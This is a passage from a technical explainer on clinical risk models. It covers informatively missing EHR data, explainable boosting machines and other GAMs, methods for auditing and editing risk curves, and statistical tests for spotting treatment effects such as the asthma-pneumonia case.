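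The third type is common in hospital data. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) examined the records of 707 patients. All had a blood pressure reading, which is routine, but more than 99% had no result for C-reactive protein or homocysteine, two blood tests that doctors order only when they see a reason. Yet many statistical methods assume that missing data belong to one of the first two types. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) reviews methods that use predictions in place of missing laboratory results, and reports that all existing ones make this assumption.

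Some developers use the doctor's judgement directly. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* describes a hospital early warning system that treats unmeasured values as normal, on the grounds that staff would have ordered the test if they had suspected a problem. Replacing the assumed normal values with estimates made predictions worse.

A missing test suggests low risk only if a doctor saw the patient and decided against the test. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* covers people whose care is often fragmented, so a missing cholesterol test may mean that they have lost contact with preventive care and is weak evidence that their risk is low. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* also points out that people with poor access to care may have sparse records, while severely ill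 patients often have full ones.

Developers can also add a missing indicator, a feature that records whether a value is absent. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) compared this option with others for predicting bloodstream infections. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* notes that indicators can improve accuracy but may create a feedback loop. If doctors know that ordering a test changes the score, they may order it differently, and the score may only reflect a suspicion they already had.

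### Using readable models to study missing values

Chen and colleagues used EBMs to study why values were missing. Their first method tests whether values are missing completely at random. The analyst replaces each missing value with a code outside the feature's normal range, such as −5, and trains the model to predict the outcome. An EBM centres each feature's curve so that its average contribution across all patients is zero. If values went missing by chance, the patients without a value are a random sample of all patients, and the contribution at −5 should be close to zero. The analyst divides the estimated contribution by its standard error to judge whether chance could explain its distance from zero.

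The test was evaluated on intensive care records from which ages had been deleted, sometimes at random and sometimes depending on other features. With 20% or 30% of ages missing, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of the datasets with random deletion, compared with 5.5% to 7% for Little's test, the standard method. But it missed about 11% of the datasets with non-random deletion, while Little's test missed none. Missing a real pattern is the worse mistake in an audit, so the new test is not clearly better. It can also fail to flag a feature whose missing values are highly informative. For example, a lab result might be missing both for healthy people who didn't need it and for ill people who never saw a doctor, and the two groups together could have an average risk.

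The second method, which seems more useful, trains a model to predict whether a value is missing, using the other features and the outcome. In MIMIC-II, an older version of the Boston database, nine such models reached AUROCs between 0.69 and almost 1, with seven above 0.84. Their curves also gave clues to why values were missing. Patients without a bilirubin result were much more likely to lack a sodium result too. Chen and colleagues traced this to how doctors order blood tests, because the comprehensive panel includes both substances, while the basic panel includes only sodium. Urea was more often missing when a patient's temperature was normal, which suggests that doctors saw less need for a blood test.

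Chen and colleagues also looked for damage done by imputation, or filling in missing values with estimates. Their main example was the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, which was missing for 60% of patients in the MIMIC-II data. They explained that doctors often pinch a fingertip first and skip the test if the colour returns quickly. The dataset used the average of the measured values, about 323, for each missing one.

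The model's curve fell sharply at exactly 323. Most patients with that recorded ratio had never had the test and had healthy lungs, so the model learned that 323 meant low risk. It would therefore underestimate the risk for patients whose true ratio was near 323, who are at higher risk. Overall accuracy hardly suffered, because the prediction was right for the much larger untested group. Chen and colleagues then wrote a program to look for such spikes at each feature's average. It flagged 4 of 13 continuous features, including one they had not spotted by eye.

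More advanced imputation did not solve the problem. Two methods that estimate each missing value from similar patients also gave the untested patients ratios that were too low, and this distorted the curve over a wider range. Both methods learn from patients who had the test, which doctors had ordered because they were worried about those patients.

Digitale and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about accuracy. They built a complete dataset from the records of 886 children on ventilators, then deleted values in different ways to create 300 incomplete versions. Carrying forward each child's last known value generally worked best, and the amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing. But they deleted values from the test and training data by the same process, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model moves to a hospital that orders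 tests differently. An average over all patients can also hide a large error in a small group, as it did for the P/F ratio.

### Patients who never enter the data

The MedisGroups data cover only hospital patients, so Ambrosino and colleagues called their two predicted groups "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient" and "admit". They list other exclusions, including 131 patients with HIV or AIDS and 346 who had been in hospital during the previous week. There were good reasons for these choices, but a doctor using the model would need to know that it was not built for the excluded patients.

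The outcome data were also incomplete. According to Cooper and colleagues, patients counted as alive once the hospital had discharged or transferred them. Someone who went home and died a week later would therefore be recorded as a survivor. This matters for a model that is supposed to identify people who will be safe at home.

The PORT data reduced both gaps by including patients treated at home and following patients for 30 days. But the study enrolled only 2,287 of 4,002 eligible patients, or 57% (Cooper et al., 2005). Patients had to consent to interviews, and those who were very ill or confused may have been less likely to take part. The study also excluded people whose X-ray findings turned out to have another likely cause, such as a blood clot in the lung, which a doctor may not yet know about when deciding whether to admit a patient.

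*A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) combined the two sources. It developed a scoring rule on the 14,199 MedisGroups inpatients, then tested it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the PORT patients. The PORT test measures how well the rule works in a group that includes people treated at home.

Developers can also create this kind of gap by keeping only patients with complete records. The researchers who studied people using cocaine or methamphetamine left out cholesterol and blood sugar tests because requiring those results would have removed many of the people with the least contact with doctors, whom the model was meant to serve.

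### Features missing at a new site

A model can also lose information when it is applied to another hospital's records. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using 24 features from 400 patients at a hospital in India. All five had an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 test patients from the same dataset. Eniolade then tested them on 97 patients from a small public sample of MIMIC-IV, 23 of whom had the disease. Seven features were missing from that sample, including appetite, swollen feet and several urine tests, so they were filled in for every patient with typical values from the Indian training data. The AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, which is close to guessing.

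Eniolade presents this as an illustration of what can go wrong, not an estimate of performance in any real clinic. The sample is meant for teaching and software development, and 23 cases are too few for precise results. He names three causes: the missing features, the lower frequency of kidney disease (24% instead of 62.5%) and an original dataset so easy that perfect scores meant little.

The missing features probably do not explain the whole drop. Eniolade defined kidney disease in the second dataset with a formula based on creatinine, which the models still had as an input. Ranking patients by creatinine alone should have separated most of the cases from the rest. A change in disease prevalence would not explain the drop either, because prevalence alone does not affect AUROC.

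The other results suggest that some models gave almost everyone a very high risk. For four of the five, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about 75 percentage points on average. A model that predicted 100% for every patient would be off by 76 points. The change in disease frequency alone would account for at most 39. One possible cause is that the datasets used different units or definitions, which comparing histograms of their values could have revealed. The study does not separate these explanations, so it cannot show how much harm the seven missing features did.

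Some models give no prediction when an input is missing. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* reports that PREDICT v3, a breast cancer model unrelated to the New Zealand heart disease model of the same name, could not score about a quarter of the patients in one cohort. This is inconvenient, but it alerts the user to the missing data. When a model fills the gap with a typical value instead, the user cannot tell from the score that an input was missing.

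Developers can prepare a model for missing inputs by hiding features at random during training. *SHIFT* (2026) tested this on survival prediction from genetic data, and its model handled an incomplete dataset better than most models that relied on imputation. But random hiding does not reproduce the gaps that arise when doctors choose whom to test, and no training method can recover what an unmeasured feature would have shown about a particular patient.

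### A data check before deployment

An auditor can look for these gaps in five steps, before examining the model itself.

**1. Draw a timeline.** Fix the moment of the decision, then write down when each recorded value comes into existence and whether staff can change it later. For a decision about admitting a pneumonia patient, part of the timeline might look like this:

| Field | When the recorded value arises | Usable for the admission decision? |
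|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | On arrival | Yes |
| History of asthma | When someone asks and writes it down | Yes, but "no" may mean "not mentioned" |
| Heart rate, blood tests | Any time in the first 48 hours | Only values from before the decision |
| Diagnosis codes | Final version after discharge | Only codes from earlier visits |

The auditor should remove any field that fails this check, or replace it with an earlier value, and then measure the model's accuracy again.

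**2. Listing the treatments.** Doctors and nurses who care for these patients should name every treatment that could change the outcome after the decision. The auditor then notes whether each treatment is in the data, whether its date and dose are recorded, and which patients tend to get it. For pneumonia, the list would include intensive care, antibiotics, oxygen and mechanical ventilation, none of which is among the 46 features. The most worrying are effective treatments that are missing from the data and go mostly to one kind of patient.

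**3. Plotting the values.** A histogram of each feature made before imputation can show a spike at a single value, such as 0, −1 or 99, or an empty range where healthy people's values should be. Heart rate in the pneumonia data has both. If someone has already filled in the missing values, a spike at the average is a warning sign. Plotting data from the old and new sites together can also reveal differences in units.

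**4. Counting missing values by outcome and site.** The auditor compares the share of missing values among patients with and without the outcome, then repeats this for each hospital and year. In US birth records described by Chen and colleagues, the father's education could be missing for two reasons. Some fathers declined to answer, and their infants had a slightly raised risk of death. Other areas used an older form that lacked the question, and the risk there was slightly below average. A single code for "missing" would have mixed the two groups, and the second group was shrinking each year as more areas adopted the new form.

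**5. Compare the training patients with those facing the decision.** For a few weeks, the new site should log every patient for whom doctors face the decision, including those they send home or transfer. The auditor can then compare these patients' age, severity of illness and diagnoses with those of the training patients, and count how many would have met the original exclusion rules. It also helps to run the model on the logged patients without showing doctors the scores. If the model gives nearly everyone the same high risk, as may have happened in the kidney disease test, the auditor will see this before any outcomes are known.

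### Gaps that no check inside the dataset can reveal

Some gaps leave no trace in the data, such as the unrecorded treatment in the invented asthma example. The timeline and the list of treatments therefore depend on people who know how the hospital works.

It is just as hard to tell whether values are missing because of what they would have shown. Suppose a hospital measures lactate in 100 of 1,000 patients. The recorded values would be the same whether the other 900 all had normal levels or 50 of them had high levels that nobody suspected. A model that predicts which patients get tested can show that doctors tested feverish patients more often, but not whether the untested patients had normal levels. To find out, the hospital would have to test a random sample of them.

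An auditor cannot use a dataset to study patients who never entered it or deaths that occurred after follow-up ended. Emergency department logs or death registries can sometimes fill these gaps. If a database stores normal and unmeasured values as the same number, the auditor needs the original charts to tell them apart. Checking the charts is probably no longer possible for the MedisGroups patients, whom 78 hospitals treated almost forty years ago.

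## Additive models whose learned effects can be read and edited

Generalized additive models (GAMs) learn a separate effect for each feature and add the effects together. An auditor can inspect each effect as a curve and change it without retraining the model. Researchers noticed the strange coding of heart rate in the pneumonia data, and the filled-in P/F ratios in the Boston data, because a curve had an odd shape.

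### From weights to curves

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so every extra year of age adds the same amount to the log-odds. A GAM replaces the weight with a function that can take any shape:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The graph of one of these functions, called a risk curve, shows how much the feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds at each value. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, the curve for age stays at −0.27 until about 50, crosses zero at 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If a patient's risk would otherwise be 10.9%, the age term makes it 8.5% at age 40 and 14.7% at age 86.

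In a GAM, a feature adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the patient's other features are. A GA2M relaxes this by adding functions of selected pairs of features:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Pair functions usually appear as heat maps. In the pneumonia model's heat map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Caruana's group attributed this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

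### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

*InterpretML* (2019) introduced the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a fast version of the GA2M, in a free software package of the same name. The package's documentation describes how the fitting works.

The program starts with every curve at zero. It computes the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and the current predictions, and fits a very small decision tree to them using only the first feature. If patients over 70 died more often than the current model predicts, the tree might split age at 70, and the program would slightly raise the age curve above 70 and slightly lower it below 70. It applies only a small fraction of the correction, recomputes the residuals, and moves on to the second feature. After the last feature it returns to the first, for up to thousands of rounds, and stops when predictions for held-back patients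 no longer improve. Each feature's trees add up to its curve, which the finished model stores as a lookup table, according to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page.

Taking small steps through the features in rotation lets correlated features share an effect. If the program always picked the feature that reduced the error most, one of two correlated features could be credited with an effect that belongs to both. But since February 2024 the software has by default mixed in "greedy" steps that favour the most useful features, and InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page warns that this may change the curves. An auditor who compares an older EBM with a newer one should check this setting first.

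After fitting the single-feature curves, the program freezes them, ranks all possible pairs of features by how well they match the residuals, and fits the best pairs in the same rotating way (Caruana, 2020, lecture slides). The pneumonia data have 46 features and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, of which the 2015 model uses ten.

Developers fit the model on many random samples of the training patients, a procedure called bagging. They average the resulting curves to get the final curve and use the spread between them as error bars. Caruana's group used 100 samples. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that this takes a lot of computing and has only a heuristic justification. They average the trees instead of summing them, which lets them derive confidence intervals for each curve, though their main theory assumes a numerical outcome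 rather than a yes-or-no one such as death. Either kind of interval shows how far a curve might move if developers collected new data of the same kind. A narrow interval around the asthma effect would confirm that the pattern is in the records but would not show what caused it.

Finally, the program centres each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adds the average it removed to b₀. Deleting a curve then leaves the average log-odds unchanged. The average predicted probability can still shift slightly, although Caruana's group concluded that deletion adds no bias to the predictions. Suppose a term adds 1 to the log-odds of half the patients and subtracts 1 from the other half, and everyone's log-odds would otherwise be −2.2. The average predicted risk is 13.5%, and deleting the term lowers it to 10%. The shift is tiny for weak effects, but developers should check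 calibration after a large edit.

### Results of the 2015 study

Caruana and colleagues trained their model on the MedisGroups data, in which 1,542 of the 14,199 patients (10.86%) died. They also built a model to predict hospital readmission within 30 days. The table gives the AUROC on test patients. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and do not provide a separate curve for each feature.

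| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The GA2M was therefore at least as accurate on the pneumonia data as the models that people could not read. It outperformed logistic regression largely because of how it used continuous features. Medical experts had divided age and the laboratory values into ranges for logistic regression, and a GA2M trained on the same ranges scored about 0.01 lower than one trained on the continuous values.

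The model has three suspicious terms, for asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. All three are yes-or-no findings from the patient's history that would make a doctor more alert. Caruana's group proposed deleting or editing the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain as well if further investigation pointed to a treatment effect.

### Reading a model with thousands of terms

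A reviewer can read through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon. The readmission model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues read it one patient at a time, sorting the terms by how much each raised that patient's risk. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Another had almost the same risk, but all six of the top terms were for drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy.

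This explains a single prediction well but is a poor way to look for hidden treatment effects. Six terms for each of three patients cover at most 18 terms. An unrecorded treatment also usually makes a feature look protective, which puts that feature at the bottom of a list that starts with the terms that raise risk most. In the readmission model, for example, people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of readmission, and many of them were dialysis patients who came in for care once or twice a week. If a hospital cut those visits because the score was low, the risk might rise.

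Developers can also shrink the model by removing terms. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) applies this to data with hundreds of features, such as a dataset with 369 features for 1,822 patients with the nerve disease ALS. It uses software functions that rescale terms and remove those set to zero. A smaller model is easier to read, but an effect that seems to have disappeared may have moved into a correlated feature.

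### An audit, term by term

To look for missing treatments, reviewers need to know how each feature affects untreated patients. A learned effect in the opposite direction is counter-causal. Doctors can write down the direction they expect for each feature before they see the curves, then mark every disagreement. For each marked curve, they ask the people who treated such patients why the group did better than expected. If they say these patients got care sooner, the team looks for treatment records or charts that could confirm it, then decides on a repair.

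Few published accounts describe clinicians reading a whole model. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes one from a hospital in Münster. Their EBM used data from 15,589 stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They started with 1,423 features and limited the model in advance so that people could read all of it. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then went through 85 curves in four hours, about three minutes per curve.

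The team found problems with 33 curves and removed 18. Five of those concerned a blood-clotting test. One showed a lower risk for certain long clotting times, but the team saw from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019. The pattern would therefore not hold for future patients. The team also removed all five pair terms, which ranked as the most important in the model, because nobody could work out their clinical meaning.

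The AUROC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 when the model was cut from 85 terms to 67, which the researchers took as a sign of better generalisation. The gain seems to come from dropping the pair terms, because the 80 single-feature curves had already reached 0.681 before the pairs were added. Removing 13 of those curves seems to have made almost no difference to the AUROC.

The team struggled to decide which curves to remove. It marked 13 as contradicting medical knowledge, but only six of these were among the 18 it removed. It kept a peak in risk at age 60 that nobody could explain. The researchers expected that another team would have chosen differently. They also warned that automatic feature selection might have discarded important confounders before anyone saw them.

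### What deletion, redrawing and retraining do

The invented hospital from earlier shows how the repairs differ. In its records, 7.2% of pneumonia patients with asthma died, compared with 11.2% of those without asthma. Under ordinary care, 30% of those with asthma would die. Suppose 10% of all patients have asthma and the model has no other strong features.

Deleting the asthma term gives everyone a predicted risk of about 11%. Patients with asthma are no longer the first to be sent home, but their predicted risk is still about a third of what their risk would be under ordinary care. Deletion is enough only if the feature has no effect on risk in untreated patients.

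The auditor can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk. If the term places patients with asthma 0.5 above other patients on the log-odds scale, their predicted risk is 17%. If it places them 1.1 above, their predicted risk is 27%. Doctors would find both versions plausible, and the auditor cannot tell from the records which is better, because they do not show who got intensive care. The size of the increase has to come from another source, such as a study that recorded treatment or a doctor's judgement.

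Retraining without the asthma feature can spread the fault to other patients. Wheezing is also among the 46 features in the real pneumonia data. Suppose that in the invented hospital 60% of patients with asthma wheeze and 10% of the others do, and that wheezing has no effect of its own. A model retrained without asthma would predict a 9.6% risk for patients who wheeze and 11.0% for those who don't, so it would treat wheezing as protective. Most patients who wheeze do not have asthma, so the error would now affect people whom the original fault did not. It would also be harder to notice, because the model would no longer have an asthma term for a reader to check.

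For a similar reason, the InterpretML documentation recommends changing a curve after fitting rather than forcing it to rise or fall during training, when the effect may shift to a correlated feature and become harder to see. Editing the curve afterward may still leave part of the effect in the model. The wheezing curve may already include part of the asthma effect, and if the model has a pair term for asthma and age, deleting the asthma curve doesn't remove it. InterpretML has one function for removing a single term and another for removing a feature along with every term that uses it.

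### Editing with GAM Changer

Developers used to make such changes in code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) introduced GAM Changer, a browser-based tool that lets doctors select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, delete it or make it rise steadily. The tool shows how each edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history with a written reason for every change, so others can check or undo it.

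The team tried it on the same pneumonia data. They deleted the asthma effect and called this a conservative edit, since the risk should arguably be higher than average. They also raised the curve for people over 100, whom the model had rated like patients 30 years younger. In a sample of 5,000 patients, that edit affected 28 people, a disproportionate number of them women, and caused two new errors.

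A third edit smoothed a sudden rise in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, so that patients just below the jump would not miss care. In 2015, Caruana's group had suggested that the jump might be an artefact, or that doctors might treat people over 85 differently. If treatment caused the jump, smoothing the curve also removes a clue that someone could have investigated.

A second model predicted whether children at a large hospital would get treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve for temperature dipped between 103 and 104°F. The physician on the team suspected that doctors had waited to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked before treating for sepsis, and flattened the dip so that these children would not look healthier than they were. For breathing rate, the physician rejected a straight line because it would have removed a plateau that made medical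 sense. Many children breathe moderately fast because of asthma or bronchiolitis, and few of them have sepsis.

The tool's accuracy figures cannot show whether an edit is right, because they come from patients treated under the old policy. Wang's team also accepted that the safeguards do not stop someone from adding bias or manipulating predictions. Of the seven data scientists interviewed, one worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want", and another preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern.

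### Different curves from the same patients

The curves also depend on the algorithm used to fit them. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets, including the pneumonia data. On the pneumonia data, the AUROC was 0.853 for an EBM and 0.852 for splines, an older method that draws smooth curves, so an auditor could not choose between them on accuracy.

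To find out which curves to trust, the researchers kept the patients' real features but replaced their outcomes with ones generated from known curves. They scored each method on how closely it recovered those curves, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. They repeated this with five sources of known curves and recorded each method's lowest score. On the pneumonia data, the lowest scores were 4 for splines, 40 for the EBM, 60 for another method based on small trees, and 64 for one that favours flat stretches with a few jumps. So two models can predict equally well on real patients even if one is much worse at recovering a known pattern.

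Smooth methods can hide details an auditor is looking for. In intensive care data, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attributed to doctors treating patients more aggressively above these round numbers. The spline curve showed none of these dips. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. At least part of the apparent treatment effect could therefore come from the algorithm, so a dip in one model's curve is not enough to establish a treatment effect.

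Greedy fitting can hide a feature's effect. In data on criminal reoffending, a greedy version of the EBM showed almost no effect of race, while the rotating version showed a clear one. The two had nearly the same AUROC. The greedy version had probably expressed the effect through correlated features, and an asthma effect could be hidden in the same way. Auditors can guard against this by fitting two or three kinds of GAM and examining every feature on which they disagree.

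### Reviewers who explain away what they see

Doctors can read risk curves fairly well. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann et al. asked doctors to judge true-or-false statements about such curves, and 83% of the answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The doctors typically rated their own understanding as "certain" despite these errors. Complicated curves were harder for them to read.

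Someone who reads a curve correctly may still fail to notice that something is wrong with it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted six problems in a dataset on income and gave it to 11 data scientists, some with a GAM and some with SHAP, a tool that explains the predictions of less readable models after training. The participants found 2.5 of the problems on average. For a tenth of the high earners, the researchers had filled in an age of 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants questioned it. One GAM user wrote that they were not sure why 38 had such a strong effect, "but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense".

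In a larger survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that people using GAMs understood the graphs better than people using SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the researchers had scrambled the feature names. But few participants in any group voiced suspicions, and most thought the model was ready to use. Experience may help. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found that experts worked more cautiously than novices, who were driven by curiosity.

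Doctors reading about their own patients might notice more than these data scientists, who were looking at income. But the Münster team reported the same habit of inventing explanations without clear evidence, and a tendency to trust the algorithm more when a curve was hard to interpret, which is where a check is most needed.

Reading the curves reveals a hidden treatment effect when it is strong enough to reverse the expected direction, but even a careful expert can easily miss one that only weakens a real risk. In the invented hospital, if only half of the patients with asthma had gone to intensive care, the model would have learned an odds ratio of about 1.7 for asthma. Any doctor would expect asthma to raise the risk of death, so the term would pass the review. But if everyone got ordinary care, 30% of patients with asthma and 12% of the others would die, an odds ratio of about 3.1.

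### Rule programs written by language models

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) returns to rules like those of the Pittsburgh rule learner. It uses a large language model to write a prediction model as a short computer program. The language model receives a statistical summary of the training data, along with thresholds and expectations from medical knowledge. It writes a first set of rules, then revises them in small steps based on their errors. The system keeps every valid version, so an auditor can trace when a rule entered the program.

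Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to leading methods on several medical datasets, with the clearest advantages when there are few patients or outcomes. They argue that an EBM's curves can be inspected but lack this kind of version history. GAM Changer already keeps a version history of edits, but not of the original training.

The medical knowledge might keep a rule such as "asthma, therefore low risk" out of the first draft. But the revision step would tend to add it, because the rule is correct in records like the Pittsburgh ones and would reduce the errors. A language model might also supply a convincing reason for the rule. Reviewers would still have to check whether each rule, like each curve, would hold for patients who did not get the usual care.

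### The dispute over readable models

In the North Carolina Medical Journal interview, Caruana says that, in his experience, every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. He favours readable models because people need to see these problems to fix them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues against the main alternative, explaining an unreadable model after training. As Kaur and colleagues summarise her argument, such explanations may not faithfully represent what the model does, so they are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

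Readable models can be less accurate, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference is often small for tabular data. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the EBM and a boosted-tree model with interactions both had an average AUROC of 0.866 across the ten datasets. But on one set of intensive care data, a random forest reached 0.860 and the EBM 0.834, so developers need to measure the difference on their own data.

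A deeper objection is that seeing an effect does not reveal its cause. A risk curve reflects the treatment patients received and is no more causal than a neural network's output. Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that readable models tempt people to interpret them causally, and that adding or removing a feature would change the other curves. Clear graphs may therefore lead a doctor to trust a model too much, which could be worse than distrusting a black box.

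Defenders can reply that clinicians are supposed to supply the causal knowledge, and that the model only has to show them where to apply it. This happened with asthma. Doctors already knew it was dangerous, so they could disagree with the rule when they read it. The reply is weaker for features about which doctors have no firm expectation, such as the three-day trend in a patient's blood calcium, which was one of the terms in the Münster model.

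This approach fails completely when the records contain no untreated patients. Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives daily aspirin to everyone admitted with certain kinds of heart disease. If staff always follow the policy, no model trained on the hospital's records can learn what would happen to these patients without aspirin, even if the model is easy to read. An auditor could still delete or redraw a term for heart disease, but would have to take the size of the correction from trials or from hospitals with a different policy.

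## Statistical tests for traces of treatment in risk curves

A reviewer reading dozens of curves by eye will miss some odd shapes and explain others away. Lengerich and colleagues therefore developed two tests that search an EBM's curves automatically. The tests rely on doctors' habit of starting treatment once a measurement passes a round number. For example, APACHE II and SOFA, two severity scores used in intensive care, both have a creatinine cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL. When doctors start an effective treatment at a threshold, the observed risk can drop suddenly at that point, or climb to a peak and then fall.

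The tests use only features and outcomes, which alone are not enough to distinguish a feature that lowers risk from one that marks well-treated patients. The tests therefore also assume that the risk of untreated patients changes smoothly and keeps rising as a measurement moves further from its healthy range. If this assumption is wrong for a feature, the tests can attribute a biological effect to treatment.

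### How a threshold produces a jump or a hump

In a hypothetical hospital, the risk of death without treatment rises in a straight line from 10% at a creatinine of 2 to 40% at 5. Treatment halves this risk. Under a strict rule, doctors treat every patient above 3.5 and nobody below. Under a loose rule, they treat nobody below 3, everybody above 4, and a steadily growing share in between.

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
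|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 30% | 40% |
| Observed risk, strict rule | 10% | 20% | 24% | 13% | 15% | 20% |
| Share treated, loose rule | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Observed risk, loose rule | 10% | 20% | 19.2% | 18.2% | 15% | 20% |

Under the strict rule, observed risk falls from 24% to 13% between 3.4 and 3.6. A model trained on these records would rate a patient at 5 as safer than one at 3.4. Under the loose rule, risk falls gradually, so the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop. The hump peaks at 3.0, where doctors begin to treat some patients, so an auditor cannot infer the official threshold from its position.

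An abrupt drop in risk on the sicker side of a threshold suggests that patients there get help that others lack, while an abrupt rise suggests that they get less help or a treatment that harms them.

Lengerich's group simulated eight cases, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. They sorted the distortions in the risk curves into the same two classes, jumps and changes of direction. They also argue that a drop in the curve means the threshold is badly placed, because patients just below it would have benefited from treatment. In the invented hospital, treating everyone with a creatinine of 3.0 or higher would prevent about 12 deaths per 100 patients whose creatinine is just below 3.5.

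### The jump test

An EBM builds each curve from small decision trees, so the curve f is a staircase. Call the positions of its steps t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and the corresponding heights y₁, y₂, y₃. To test for a jump at tⱼ, the program makes a second curve, f̃, which replaces the staircase around tⱼ with a straight ramp:

f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) · (x − tⱼ₋₁)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁) for tⱼ₋₁ ≤ x < tⱼ₊₁

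f̃(x) = f(x) everywhere else

The rest of the model stays the same. The program then computes how probable the patients' actual outcomes are under each version and takes the difference of the logarithms:

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

For a yes-or-no outcome, each of these log-likelihoods is

Σᵢ [Yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − Yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where Yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of death. Anyone implementing the test should use this full expression, because the shortened formula printed in the paper omits part of it.

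A large positive T means a sudden step fits the outcomes much better than a ramp does. Suppose the death rate is 24% on the step just below 3.5 and 13% on the step just above it, with patients spread evenly along both. With 100 patients on each step, T would be about 0.7 on average, and the outcomes would be only twice as probable under the step as under the ramp. With 1,000 on each, T would be about 7, and the outcomes would be more than 900 times as probable. The test can therefore miss a large jump where there are few patients.

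Confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, the refitting on random samples that also gives an EBM its error bars. The researchers used 100 samples.

Two problems remain even with these intervals. First, trees can only make steps, and the program has chosen their positions to fit the same patients, which favours finding a jump over a smooth change. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, tree-based models showed a jump even when the outcomes came from a smooth curve. Second, the method tests every step of every curve, so some will look convincing by chance, and its published description includes no correction for this. An auditor can reduce both problems by computing T on held-back patients and checking whether the jump also appears at nearby values where no treatment rule changes.

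### The hump test

To look for a hump, the program computes a slope around each step:

sⱼ = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The published formula has a misplaced subscript, but this is clearly the intended meaning. The program drops the slopes that equal zero and keeps only the signs of the others. Under the loose rule in the invented hospital, the signs would be positive up to 3, negative from 3 to 4, and positive again above 4.

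Real curves are less tidy, and the signs might run + + + − + + − − + − −. A changepoint algorithm estimates where such a sequence most probably switches from mostly plus to mostly minus, so a single stray minus does not count as a turn. Bootstrapping again gives confidence intervals. The algorithm ignores the size of the slopes, so a long decline too shallow to matter to patients can count as much as a steep one. An auditor therefore also needs to check how far the risk falls.

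Lengerich's group searches only for concave turns, where risk rises and then falls. Convex turns, where risk falls and then rises, can usually be explained without treatment, since very low and very high values of many measurements are both dangerous and the healthy range lies between them. The creatinine curve for the pneumonia patients has a convex turn at about 1 mg/dL, in the healthy range, and a suspicious concave turn at about 3.5 mg/dL. Searching only for concave turns avoids many false alarms, but it could also miss a treatment effect. If doctors treated moderately ill patients and considered the sickest beyond help, the treatment would produce a convex turn.

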